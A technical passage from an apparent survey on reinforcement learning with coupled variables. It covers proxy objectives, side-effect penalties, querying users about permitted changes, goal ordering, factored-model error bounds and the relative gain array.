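A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting how hard the agent optimises. The agent maximises $\lambda$ times its proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline policy that uses no information about the environment or people's preferences. However tight the limit on the proxy's information, optimising some proxy within that limit does better than the baseline for some value of $\lambda$, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually perform. The result gives no method for finding the right $\lambda$. In the recommendation example, the best time to stop is when all four attributes reach 5, but nothing unusual happens to the proxy score then.

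### Updating the objective or holding the rest fixed

A designer who watches all the attributes can change the objective before it starts to do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest building the proxy objective from the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. They prove that, with this choice and a robot that is efficient in the sense explained below, any gain in the proxy close to that state is also a gain in utility.

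In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer was right to name revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the system should stop optimizing revenue and engagement.

This remedy requires the designer to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those that were too hard to measure for the original objective. The robot must change the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and must not interfere with the updates. It must also be efficient, lowering omitted attributes only when this helps the named ones. A wasteful robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Without the efficiency assumption, the designer can guarantee against a loss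 only by switching the robot off at once.

The method can also stop guaranteeing improvement before the robot reaches the best state. Suppose the designer can name two attributes, and the four values are 2, 2, 2 and 9.4, for a total of only about 15.4. The three low attributes are equally sensitive, so whichever two the designer names, the robot might take resources from a low attribute left unnamed instead of from the high one.

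Alternatively, the robot could hold every omitted attribute fixed. If the proxy is the person's utility with the omitted attributes set to their present values, then the two agree in every state the robot is allowed to reach. Optimizing the proxy therefore cannot lower the person's utility, but it may not raise it either. When revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resource. The other two units are already split in the best way between revenue and engagement, so the total stays at 16.

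Combining the two remedies removes this obstacle. At each update, the designer names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. In the example, the robot can first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises the total to 18. It can then trade well-being and engagement in the same way, which raises the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges to a best possible state when $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, but it needs both a well-informed designer and a robot that can hold the other attributes fixed. The distance penalties and impact measures of the previous section only approximate holding those attributes fixed, and they cannot protect a variable that nobody has thought to measure.

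### Asking which variables may change

An agent that knows the state variables but not which ones the user cares about can ask the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study this in factored MDPs. Their agent sorts the variables into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It treats the uncertain ones as forbidden until the user gives permission. It then looks for the best policy that never changes a forbidden variable from its starting value, even temporarily.

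In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box. The table adds made-up times and a slow route that changes nothing:

| Route | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| across the carpet | carpet | 4 |
| past box 1 | box 1, door | 5 |
| past box 2 | box 2, door | 6 |
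| around the boxes | door | 8 |
| the long way round | nothing | 10 |

The robot should ask only about variables that it would change under some possible set of answers. To find them, it first plans as if it were free to change every uncertain variable, and this plan dirties the carpet. It then plans again, forbidden from dirtying the carpet, and this plan moves box 1 and opens the door. It continues until no new variables appear. Another door and a third box never appear, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. The earlier backward search would drop the carpet, because a dirty carpet has no effect on the reward.

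The user may not want to answer many questions, so suppose the robot can ask about only $k$ variables, all at once. Let $u(q,c)$ be the value of its best safe policy after it asks about the variables in $q$, if $c$ is the set that the user would really allow it to change. The maximum regret of a query is the most the robot could lose by not asking a better one of the same size:

$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\, \big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big]$$

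The robot chooses the query with the smallest maximum regret. If it can ask about two variables, it should choose the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the user doesn't let it dirty the carpet but would have let it open the door and move box 1. The robot then takes 8 minutes when a better query would have let it take 5, a regret of 3. If it asks about the door and box 1 instead, it may miss the chance to cross the carpet, and the maximum regret is 6.

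Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Over 1,500 trials, it found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A greedy method often did as well as theirs when the robot could ask about only a few variables, but it fell behind as that number grew. The choice of method hardly mattered when the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

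The number of plans the robot has to compute can double with each relevant variable, so large problems require shortcuts. Shortcuts in choosing the questions make those questions less useful but don't make the robot less safe, because it still refuses to change anything without permission. The basic method also assumes that answers about different variables are independent and that a yes or no is enough. A user might allow the robot to open a door only if it closes the door afterwards, and such conditions increase the number of cases to plan for.

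Sometimes no route is known to be safe at the start. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to minimize the expected number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. Without the long way round, for example, every route would need either the carpet or the door, so if the user refused permission for both, the robot could stop without asking about the boxes. The new method needed fewer questions than greedy methods and less computation than an exhaustive search.

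These methods work only for variables in the agent's model. If the state does not record whether the cat is indoors, the robot cannot ask whether it may let the cat out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It proposes that the agent learn about side effects from user feedback, or that people change the surroundings to make the damage less likely. Feedback may arrive only after the first rug is dirty, so it suits damage that people can tolerate once.

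## How do single-variable objectives fail when variables are coupled?

Single-variable objectives fail in three main ways when variables are coupled, that is, when changing one variable also changes another or requires changing it. The agent may leave its target alone because changing it would cause side effects that are penalized. It may never learn to affect the target because it can do so only through another variable. Or it may achieve one variable's goal in a way that undoes another's. A designer needs to know which failure has occurred because each calls for a different fix. For example, weakening the side-effects penalty may get an idle agent to act, but it will not help a robot that never touches the box it is supposed to move.

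### When the target cannot change alone

Suppose that every way of changing a skill's target also changes something else. Let $g$ be the extra reward that the agent earns on the target by acting instead of doing nothing. Let $c$ be the smallest change to the non-target variables that acting requires, measured as a scaled distance before multiplying by the penalty strength $\lambda$. Acting scores $g - \lambda c$ more than doing nothing, so the best skill does nothing when

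$$\lambda c > g, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \lambda > \frac{g}{c}$$

In a hypothetical example with a gain of 2 and an unavoidable change of 0.3, the threshold is about 6.7. Acting scores 0.8 more than doing nothing with a penalty strength of 4, but 1 less with a strength of 10. Colaço Carr and colleagues report both strengths for the same experiments with VIC and DIAYN, 10 in the main text and 4 in the appendix. In this example, the choice between them would determine whether the skill acts at all.

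A skill that does nothing is easy to mistake for a successful one, because it has no side effects and further training does not improve its score. The designer also has to check whether the target variable ever changes. If it never does, the skill has failed only if the designer would have accepted the side effect of changing it. For example, if the only way to clear a pipe floods the cellar, it may be better to leave the pipe blocked.

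The gain $g$ is a difference between two rewards, so a skill can have a negative total score and still act. In VIC, for example, doing nothing earns a very low reward if the discriminator has learned to associate the skill with a change in its target, which makes $g$ larger and raises the threshold.

A penalty is most useful when the agent has a choice of methods. Suppose there is also a slower method, with a gain of 1.5 and a change of only 0.1. The agent uses the fast method when $\lambda$ is below 2.5, the slow one when $\lambda$ is between 2.5 and 15, and neither when $\lambda$ is above 15. The designer can aim for the middle range. If the variables are so tightly coupled that only the fast method exists, there is no middle range, and the penalty either leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged or stops it altogether.

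### Why DUSDi uses a weak penalty

The same threshold explains why Hu and colleagues keep DUSDi's penalty strength, $\lambda$, below 1, as in the earlier example of the robot that needs a crowbar to open a crate. The limit is 1 because DUSDi measures the reward and the penalty in the same units, and the other variables cannot carry more information about a component's setting than the setting itself contains. If the component's own variable reveals the setting perfectly, the penalty is therefore at most $\lambda$ times the reward, so any strength below 1 leaves a positive net reward.

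When control is imperfect, a strength below 1 may still be too high. Suppose the crowbar works only half the time. At one setting the robot fetches the crowbar and tries to open the crate, and at the other it does neither. The crate carries only 0.31 bits of information about the setting, while the crowbar's position carries a full bit. With a strength of 0.5, the robot scores −0.19, which is worse than the 0 it would score by leaving everything alone. With DUSDi's usual strength of 0.1, it scores 0.21.

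As with the coffee cup, the robot could also avoid the penalty by fetching the crowbar at both settings but using it at only one, so that the side effect is the same at both. Colaço Carr and colleagues expect this problem whenever variables are entangled, meaning that changes in one are correlated with changes in others. Strengthening DUSDi's penalty can therefore lead to unnecessary changes as well as idle skills.

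### Treasure in the mud

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested both penalties in MudWorld, a gridworld with a patch of mud, a piece of treasure and a puddle. The agent cannot collect the treasure without getting muddy. While it is muddy, it leaves mud on the clean cells it crosses. It can wash in the puddle, but walking there makes more cells muddy.

The state has four variables: the agent's position, whether the agent is muddy, whether it has collected the treasure, and how many cells are muddy. The state does not include which cells are muddy, but the count is enough for optimal behavior because the agent should always leave as little mud as possible. Each method had 16 skills of up to 20 steps. For the focused methods and DUSDi, 2 skills targeted the treasure and 14 targeted the position.

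This example uses invented numbers to show why a distance penalty can work here even though the agent has to get muddy. Forty cells can hold mud, the treasure is worth a gain of 2, the route to the puddle crosses four clean cells, and the penalty strength is 10. The table ignores the agent's position.

| What the skill does | Gain | Agent muddy at the end | Muddy cells | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
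| leaves the treasure | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| collects it and stays in the mud | 2 | yes | 0 | 10 | −8 |
| collects it and washes | 2 | no | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Being muddy is a yes-or-no variable, so it adds the full 10 to the penalty, while four muddy cells out of 40 add only 1. The agent therefore does best by collecting the treasure and washing, which replaces the penalty of 10 with a penalty of 1. If the route to the puddle crossed more than eight clean cells, the penalty would exceed 2 and the agent would leave the treasure.

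In the actual task, the agent started in the top-left corner and had 60 steps to collect the treasure and reach the bottom-right corner, crossing fewer than five muddy cells. It received a reward of 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. Over 50 training runs per method, only the agents with focused skills learned the task.

With DUSDi's treasure skills, the agent went into the mud and did not wash afterwards. If it is still muddy when the skill ends, it will leave a trail on its way to the corner, so a side effect of one skill can ruin the next. Colaço Carr and colleagues also tried other penalty strengths for DUSDi in this environment, but its performance did not improve.

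In another test, the agents earned a proxy reward for collecting the treasure, washing and reaching the corner, regardless of how many cells they made muddy. Agents with focused skills still completed the true task, while the others earned the proxy reward but left too much mud to complete it.

Varying the penalty's strength, again over 50 runs, gives the clearest evidence that the penalty helps. At a strength of 0, agents with focused skills could not do the task, although they had the same variables and two treasure skills. Performance generally improved as the strength rose, then got slightly worse when it was very high. By the calculation above, a high enough strength should stop the treasure skills completely. The small decline suggests that most runs stayed below that point.

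Results from one small gridworld show that a distance penalty can cope with an unavoidable side effect and that the penalty was necessary in this case, but not how often this will work elsewhere. The 50 runs repeat the training in the same world, so they only measure how much results vary because of randomness in training. The coupling is also fairly mild, because the agent can wash and the task allows up to four muddy cells. A more informative test would move the puddle further away a few cells at a time and record when the treasure skills stop working.

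### When the agent can reach the target only through another variable

A robot can move a box only by moving itself into contact with it. This is a problem even without a penalty, because the agent gets no useful reward for the box until it discovers how to move it.

Cathomen and colleagues had this problem when they added a box, a half-metre cube weighing 10 kg, to the simulated world of their four-legged robot. They included the box's position and orientation among the variables the robot should learn to control. The robot rarely touched the box, so the reward for the box was weak, and no useful skills emerged.

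Such a reward can be weak. Suppose two skills would push the box in opposite directions, but the robot reaches it in only one run out of a hundred. The box's final position then carries 0.01 bits of information about which skill ran, compared with 1 bit if the robot reached it every time. The robot can earn a full bit just by walking to a different place under each skill. The box adds so little to the total reward that noise in the other rewards can easily hide its contribution.

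Cathomen and colleagues added two kinds of exploration bonus. Random network distillation rewards an agent for reaching states where a trained network poorly predicts the output of a fixed, random network. The predictions improve with training, so the bonus is highest in unfamiliar states. Here the predictions improved so quickly that the bonus had mostly disappeared before the robot discovered what it could do with the box.

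The other bonus, based on upper confidence bounds, used several value functions and rewarded the robot for going where their estimates disagreed. These estimates were poor and kept disagreeing, so the bonus stayed high without the robot learning anything, and the robot's behaviour became unstructured. Neither bonus specifically rewarded the robot for approaching the box.

They later made the problem easier by letting simple collisions move the box. They kept the robot's existing walking policy fixed and trained a second policy to direct it, using a METRA reward for the box's position. This led to the forceful collisions mentioned earlier, because the robot had learned to walk without a box nearby and had no gentle way of handling one. The robot could now control the box's position, but not safely enough for real hardware.

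A side-effects penalty can make this kind of learning even harder. In the invented example, moving the box gains 2 and the unavoidable change is 0.3. If the robot changes its own position by 0.3 on every attempt but moves the box on only 1% of them, the expected gain is 0.02, and the threshold for the penalty strength falls from 6.7 to about 0.07. A penalty strength that would be fine for a skilled robot can therefore stop a beginner from practising.

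This is hard to predict from the dependency graph. The graph has an arrow from the robot's position to the box's, so a backward search from the box would correctly identify both as variables to track. But the arrow does not show that the robot affects the box only when they touch.

### When one goal undoes another

Two goals can be easy to achieve separately, and possible to achieve together, but still interfere with each other. The classic example is the Sussman anomaly. Block A is on a table with block C on top of it, and block B is on the table by itself. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Its two goals are to have A on B and B on C.

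If the agent starts with the goal for A, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then cannot put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts with the goal for B, it puts B on C, but C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. The first and last moves serve the goal for A, and the middle one serves the goal for B.

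The program HACKER (Sussman, 1973, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*) kept a library of procedures and wrote new ones when none of them fitted a problem. It first planned as if it could achieve each goal independently, then corrected the plan when the goals interfered (Korf, 1985, *Macro-Operators*).

An additive reward can also make a short-sighted agent stop after achieving one goal. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for each goal that currently holds, putting B on C immediately and then stopping earns 1 per step from the first move. The three-move solution earns 0, then 1, then 2 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the solution is worth 17.1 and stopping early is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, they are worth 1.5 and 2, so the agent prefers to stop early.

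The solution is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. If the agent has already put B on C by mistake, it must give up its current reward to start again, which is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.75. A low discount factor can stop separate learners from waiting forever, but here it makes the agent more likely to get stuck.

### What makes an order of goals safe

An order is safe if the agent can achieve the goals one after another without having to undo any it has already achieved. A set of goals with such an order is called serializable. Korf used the term in 1985, and later work often cites his 1987 paper for it. This must be true however the agent achieved the earlier goals. For example, putting B on C and then A on B works if C is already on the table, but not if C is still on A.

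This also means that a designer can sometimes fix the problem by changing which variables the objective mentions, without changing the environment. Korf points out that the trouble with the blocks disappears if "C on the table" is added as a goal, since the agent can then build the stack from the bottom up.

*Regression Planning Networks* (2019) summarises a classification of goals that comes from Korf. The examples for independent and serializable goals below are new.

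| Type of goals | How the agent can achieve them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | in any order | open a door, switch on a lamp |
| Serializable | in a fixed order | build a stack from the bottom up |
| Block-serializable | in order, but some only together | heat a pan, with the pan on the stove |
| Non-serializable | only all together | solve a Rubik's Cube |

The Rubik's Cube is the standard example of a problem where the agent has to undo goals it has already achieved. Once some of the pieces are in the right place, the agent generally has to move them to get the others right. Korf found that every published solution did this, at least temporarily.

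Korf also tested whether the number of correct pieces is a good measure of progress. He used the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has 3,674,160 positions, few enough for a computer to find the distance of each one from the solution. The average distance is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. He compared these distances with four simple scores, including the number of pieces in the right position and orientation. For almost every value of each score, the average distance was within about 10% of 8.76. The main exceptions were positions that looked nearly solved, which were further from the solution than average.

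A reward of 1 for each correct piece of a Rubik's Cube is an additive reward with one term per piece. The total is highest when the cube is solved, so an agent that could plan all the way to the solution would still solve it. But an agent that looks only a few moves ahead would get no useful guidance from this reward. Korf concluded that any useful score for the cube was probably complicated.

If the penalty compared only the start and end of a skill, the usual solutions could move solved pieces and put them back without penalty. A penalty at every step would discourage these solutions, and the rule that Zhang and colleagues use for protected variables would forbid them.

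### When the graph guarantees a safe order

Brafman and Domshlak (2011), in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, study problems in which each action changes only one variable but may require others to have particular values. They draw a graph with an arrow from one variable to another if changing the second can require a particular value of the first. If the graph has no cycles and every action can be reversed, the agent can achieve the goals one at a time in an order that follows from the graph.

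Suppose a robot can open a cupboard only while the power is on, and the owner wants the cupboard open and the power off. The robot should open the cupboard first, because switching off the power afterwards won't close it. In general, the robot should bring each variable to its goal value before doing the same for the variables it depends on. Williams and Nayak used this kind of structure in a planner for NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft, where each command changed one piece of hardware and the planner could reverse the change.

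If the robot cannot reverse its actions, the graph may not be enough to find a safe order for them. Suppose the robot can switch the power off but not on again. It can open the cupboard only with the power on, and remove a panel only with the power off. To do both, it has to open the cupboard first. But the graph has the same kind of arrow from the power to the cupboard as to the panel, so it does not show which comes first. Brafman and Domshlak prove that finding a safe order can be NP-complete for more complicated graphs without cycles, which means no known method is fast in every case.

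Even a safe order does not guarantee a short plan. In one of their examples, the agent can change a variable only if the variable before it is 1 and all earlier ones are 0. It can always change the first variable. With three variables, the shortest way to set only the last one to 1 takes seven moves:

$$000 \to 100 \to 110 \to 010 \to 011 \to 111 \to 101 \to 001$$

The order is safe because the agent sets the third variable, then resets the second, then the first. But with $n$ variables the plan takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a trillion for forty variables. If the agent cared only about the third variable, it could stop after four of the seven moves. The other three undo the side effects.

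These guarantees do not cover MudWorld, where stepping into the mud changes the agent's position and makes it muddy in a single action. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) uses a more general definition that orders whole states instead of variables. It requires that an agent moving from one subgoal to the next can never return to an earlier one. This prevents the agent from alternating forever between two goals that undo each other, although it could still reach a dead end.

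### Goals that cannot hold at the same time

Sometimes no order works because no state satisfies all the goals. Cathomen and colleagues tested this by dividing their robot's position into four variables, one for each quarter of the plane. Each variable had its own skill component and METRA reward. The components conflicted because the robot can be in only one quarter at a time.

Cathomen and colleagues expected their adjustable weights to resolve the conflict, but the weights made no significant difference here. They suspect this is because the weights changed only the policy's reward. The networks that calculate the reward for each quarter still trained equally on all the data, including runs in which that quarter had almost no weight and the robot had no reason to go there.

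## How is coupling measured, and how much error does it cause?

A designer can measure coupling in three ways: by how badly a model predicts the next state when it ignores some dependencies, by how quickly the influence of variables fades with distance, or by how much harder it is to change one variable while holding another fixed. The first two measures give bounds on the error in an agent's value estimates. The third comes from industrial engineering and is the closest to what a skill with a side-effects penalty has to do. All three can be misleading when coupling varies by state.

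### The gap between the true model and a factored one

*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* measures how far a factored model is from the true one. The designer divides the state variables into groups $G_1, \dots, G_K$ and chooses a scope $Z_k$ of variables and actions that each group may depend on. The gap is the largest error that the resulting product makes in any transition probability:

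$$\Delta_P = \max_{x,a,x'} \Big| P(x' \mid x,a) - \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_k\big(x'[G_k] \mid (x,a)[Z_k]\big) \Big|$$

If the model omits a variable that matters, $P_k$ can be any weighted average over that variable's values, and the paper's definition uses the average that gives the largest error.

One source of error is correlation between the groups. Suppose the office robot spills its coffee with probability 0.1 on each move and drops the mail exactly when it spills. A model that treats the two losses as independent gives a probability of 0.01 for losing both, which is too low by 0.09. The other source is an ignored dependence. In the ring of computers, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if it doesn't. A model that ignores the neighbour must use the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.2375 in one of them.

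The paper also bounds the error in the Q-values of an agent that learns the factored model from samples and plans with it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability

$$\max_{x,a} \big|\hat Q(x,a) - Q^*(x,a)\big| \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_R$$

Here $\Delta_R$ is the largest error from writing the reward as a sum of small-scope terms. The sampling error $\epsilon$ shrinks as the agent collects data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

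$$N \approx \frac{m}{\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $m$ is the number of starting combinations it has to test. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many samples. The other two terms are a bias that comes from the factoring itself, so they stay the same however much data the agent collects.

Both parts of the error depend heavily on the discount factor. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the samples needed for the same $\epsilon$ by 1,000 and raises the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ from 90 to 9,900. A gap of 0.01 can then add 99 to the error instead of 0.9, which makes the bound almost uninformative because no value can exceed 100. The factor has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator because a wrong prediction of the next state can cause an error of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in later reward, and the mistake can recur over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

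### Many small errors

The bound can be too low because this definition of the gap counts only the largest error on a single next state, and many tiny errors can add up in a large state space. Suppose the next state is always a random string of ten bits with an even number of 1s, and the agent earns 1 per step when the number is even. Each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the factored model assigns equal probability to all 1,024 strings. Its largest single error is 1/1,024, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound on the bias is only 0.09. But the model predicts a reward on only half of the future steps, so it underestimates the value by 4.5.

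Total variation distance fixes this. It is half the sum of the errors over all next states, which is 0.5 in this example. The bound on the bias becomes 45, which is very loose but at least true. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that this distance also splits into the two sources of error:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, \hat P) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big(P, \prod_i P_i\Big) + \sum_i D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_i, \hat P_i)$$

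$P_i$ is the true distribution of variable $i$'s next value, and $\hat P_i$ is the model's distribution for it. The correlation term is 0.18 for the coffee and the mail. The sum has one term per variable, so a designer can see which variable's missing dependences cause the most error.

### Larger scopes or fewer samples

Small scopes can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a system consists of ten independent parts, each with 100 combinations of states and actions. The whole system has $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combinations, and a standard method needs samples in proportion to that number. The factored method needs samples in proportion to about 100, the tenth root of that number. The figure is 100 rather than 1,000 because the parts share no inputs, so each sample can provide data on all ten at once.

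Even when parts have some inputs in common, one sample can often test several of them. In the ring of four machines, suppose the agent wants to learn what happens when nobody reboots anything. Machine 2 depends on machines 1 and 2, and machine 4 depends on machines 3 and 4, so four starting states are enough to test both. Another four test machines 1 and 3, for a total of eight instead of sixteen. A ring of forty machines also needs only eight, instead of over a trillion. Finding the best way to share samples is a version of the graph colouring problem. The method assumes that the agent can start a simulator in any state, which few real systems allow.

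Small scopes introduce bias. The paper tested this on a problem with four variables of five values each, whose transitions do not factor exactly. Over 200 trials, splitting the variables into four groups worked best with few samples, two groups with a moderate number, and one group with many. The table shows why with a rough calculation that uses the formula above with $\gamma = 0.9$, ignores constants and actions, and assumes biases of 1, 0.3 and 0.

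| Samples | Four groups ($m=5$) | Two groups ($m=25$) | One group ($m=625$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **1.7** | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | **0.5** | 0.8 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 | **0.1** |

The 2025 conference version of *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* gives a more practical example, a battery at a wind farm. The state is the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge. Wind power has a weak effect on the price, which the factored model ignores. With 60,000 data points, about a year's worth, the factored method had 19.3% lower penalty costs than the same kind of method without factoring. With much more data, a designer could put wind and price in one group and remove the part of the bias that comes from ignoring this effect.

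Variables can be hard to control separately even when the gap is small. A model of the ring of computers with the correct arrows has a gap of zero, however strongly the machines affect one another, and so does an accurate model of the crate that the robot can open only with a crowbar. The gap measures what a model leaves out, so a designer can use it to judge whether the model is safe to plan with, but not whether a skill for the crate will have to move the crowbar.

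### How quickly influence fades with distance

In a large network, a designer may want to know how far away a variable has to be before the agent can ignore it. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks in which every node has its own state, action and reward. A node's next state depends on its own action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. Examples include traffic lights, towns in an epidemic, and wireless users who share access points.

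Let $Q_i$ be the expected future reward of node $i$ under a fixed policy. Take two situations that are identical up to $\kappa$ links from node $i$ and differ only further away. Exponential decay means that, for some $c$ and some $\rho$ below 1,

$$|Q_i - Q_i'| \le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

Qu and colleagues prove that discounting guarantees this, with $\rho = \gamma$ and $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$, where rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$. Influence moves at most one link per step, so a difference $\kappa+1$ links away cannot change node $i$'s reward for the first $\kappa+1$ steps. The discounted rewards after that total at most $\gamma^{\kappa+1}\,\bar r/(1-\gamma)$.

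An agent can therefore estimate $Q_i$ from the nodes within $\kappa$ links and ignore the rest, with an error of at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$. The distance needed for a given error depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\bar r = 1$, keeping the error below 0.1 requires looking 4 links away if $\gamma = 0.5$, 43 links if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 687 links if $\gamma = 0.99$. The guarantee is of little use in a star-shaped network, because every machine is within two links of every other.

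The guarantee also requires local policies, in which each node chooses its action from its own state. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves the same result for nodes that also observe their neighbours, and *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still relies on it. The guarantee can fail when a single agent controls everything. If an administrator always reboots the failed machine with the lowest number, the state of machine 1 can determine whether machine 40 works at the next step, however far apart they are. Many factored MDPs have a single agent of this kind, so a sparse dependency graph is not enough to justify ignoring distant variables.

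Influence can also fade more slowly. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies polynomial decay, both in Q-functions and in how much a node's action depends on distant nodes. If influence falls as the inverse square of the distance, including nodes up to 20 links away instead of 10 reduces the error only fourfold, compared with about a thousandfold under exponential decay with $\rho = 0.5$.

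### When discounting does not help

Decay at rate $\gamma$ reveals little about coupling, because discounting produces the same rate even when neighbours affect each other as strongly as possible. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) study when influence still fades without discounting. In general it doesn't, because average-reward problems can encode hard problems such as graph colouring, in which a choice at one node can restrict the choices at every other.

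They give a condition that does guarantee decay. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change, in total variation, that node $j$'s present state can make to the distribution of node $i$'s next state. For $C_{ii}$, the node's own action may change as well. If

$$\sum_j C_{ij} \le \rho < 1 \quad \text{for every node } i$$

then influence decays at rate $\rho$ with no discounting, and at rate $\gamma\rho$ with it. Suppose a node's own state and action can shift its next state by at most 0.3, and each of its two neighbours by at most 0.1. Then $\rho = 0.5$, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent has to look only 3 links away to keep the error below 0.1, compared with 43.

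This condition is hard to meet. In the ring of computers, suppose each machine has its own controller that can reboot it at any time. A neighbour can change a machine's chance of working by up to 0.475, and the machine's own state and controller can change it by up to 0.976. The sum is 1.45, so the guarantee does not apply. Most of this total comes from the controller's effect on its own machine, which is little evidence of harmful coupling. If an action could set a variable to either of two values with certainty, $C_{ii}$ alone would be 1. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in numerical tests influence decayed in many randomly generated networks.

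Even where the condition fails, the individual $C_{ij}$ show a designer which pairs of variables interact strongly. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed Stochastic Optimization for Weakly Coupled Systems with Applications to Wireless Communications*, also use one number per pair, which multiplies the effect of one transmitter's actions on another's queue. They approximate the value by a sum with one term per transmitter when all these numbers are small, and bound the error by treating the network as a slightly disturbed version of one without interference.

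### The price of changing one variable alone

A skill with a side-effects penalty has to change its target variable without changing the others. Chemical plant engineers have the same problem when they want to change a temperature but not a pressure. In 1966, Bristol proposed a measure for it, the relative gain array, which the textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* explains in detail.

Suppose two rooms share a thin wall, and each has a unit that can heat or cool. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the changes in the units' settings, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the resulting changes in temperature:

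$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ u_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If unit 2 stays as it is, turning unit 1 up by 1 warms room 1 by 1 degree, but it also warms room 2 by 0.9. To keep room 2 the same, unit 2 has to cool by 0.9. That takes 0.81 degrees away from room 1, which ends up only 0.19 degrees warmer. The relative gain is the ratio of the two effects:

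$$\lambda_{11} = \frac{\text{effect with the other input fixed}}{\text{effect with the other output fixed}} = \frac{1}{0.19} \approx 5.3$$

For any two-by-two gain matrix with entries $g_{ij}$, it equals $1/\big(1 - g_{12}g_{21}/(g_{11}g_{22})\big)$. The price of changing one variable alone rises slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Entries off the diagonal | Effect on room 1 with room 2 fixed | Relative gain | Settings that warm only room 1, by 1 degree |
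|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 and −0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 5.3 and −4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 50 | 50.3 and −49.7 |

If neither unit can change by more than 1 and the entries are 0.9, the agent can warm room 1 by at most 0.19 degrees without affecting room 2. A strict penalty on room 2's temperature would therefore rule out most of what the skill could otherwise do.

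A large relative gain also makes control sensitive to errors, because the result is a small difference between two large effects. Suppose the agent chooses the settings 5.3 and −4.7, but unit 1 delivers 10% too much. Room 1 then warms by about 1.5 degrees instead of 1, and room 2 by about 0.5 instead of 0. If the model puts the effect of unit 1 on room 1 at 1 but the true effect is 0.81, the two rooms always change in the same proportion, and no settings can warm one without the other. In general, a relative error of $1/\lambda$ in one entry can make separate control impossible.

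The textbook treats relative gains of about 5 to 10 or more as a sign that a plant is fundamentally hard to control. Its model of a distillation column has a relative gain of 35. Holding the second output fixed cuts the effect of the first input on the first output from 87.8 to about 2.5. An error of less than 3% in one entry of the gain matrix could make it impossible to control the two outputs separately.

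Relative gains can also be negative. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on process control, gives an example in which strengthening the controller on the second variable first weakens an input's effect on the first variable and then reverses it. A controller that kept moving the input in the original direction would then increase its own error. Engineers therefore try to pair each input with an output for which the relative gain is close to 1, and avoid pairs with a negative one. Someone who assigns skill components to variables could use the same test.

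The array has the advantage of not depending on units. Measuring one room in Fahrenheit would change the entries of the gain matrix but not the relative gains. The distance penalty in the earlier section, by contrast, needs a scale for every variable.

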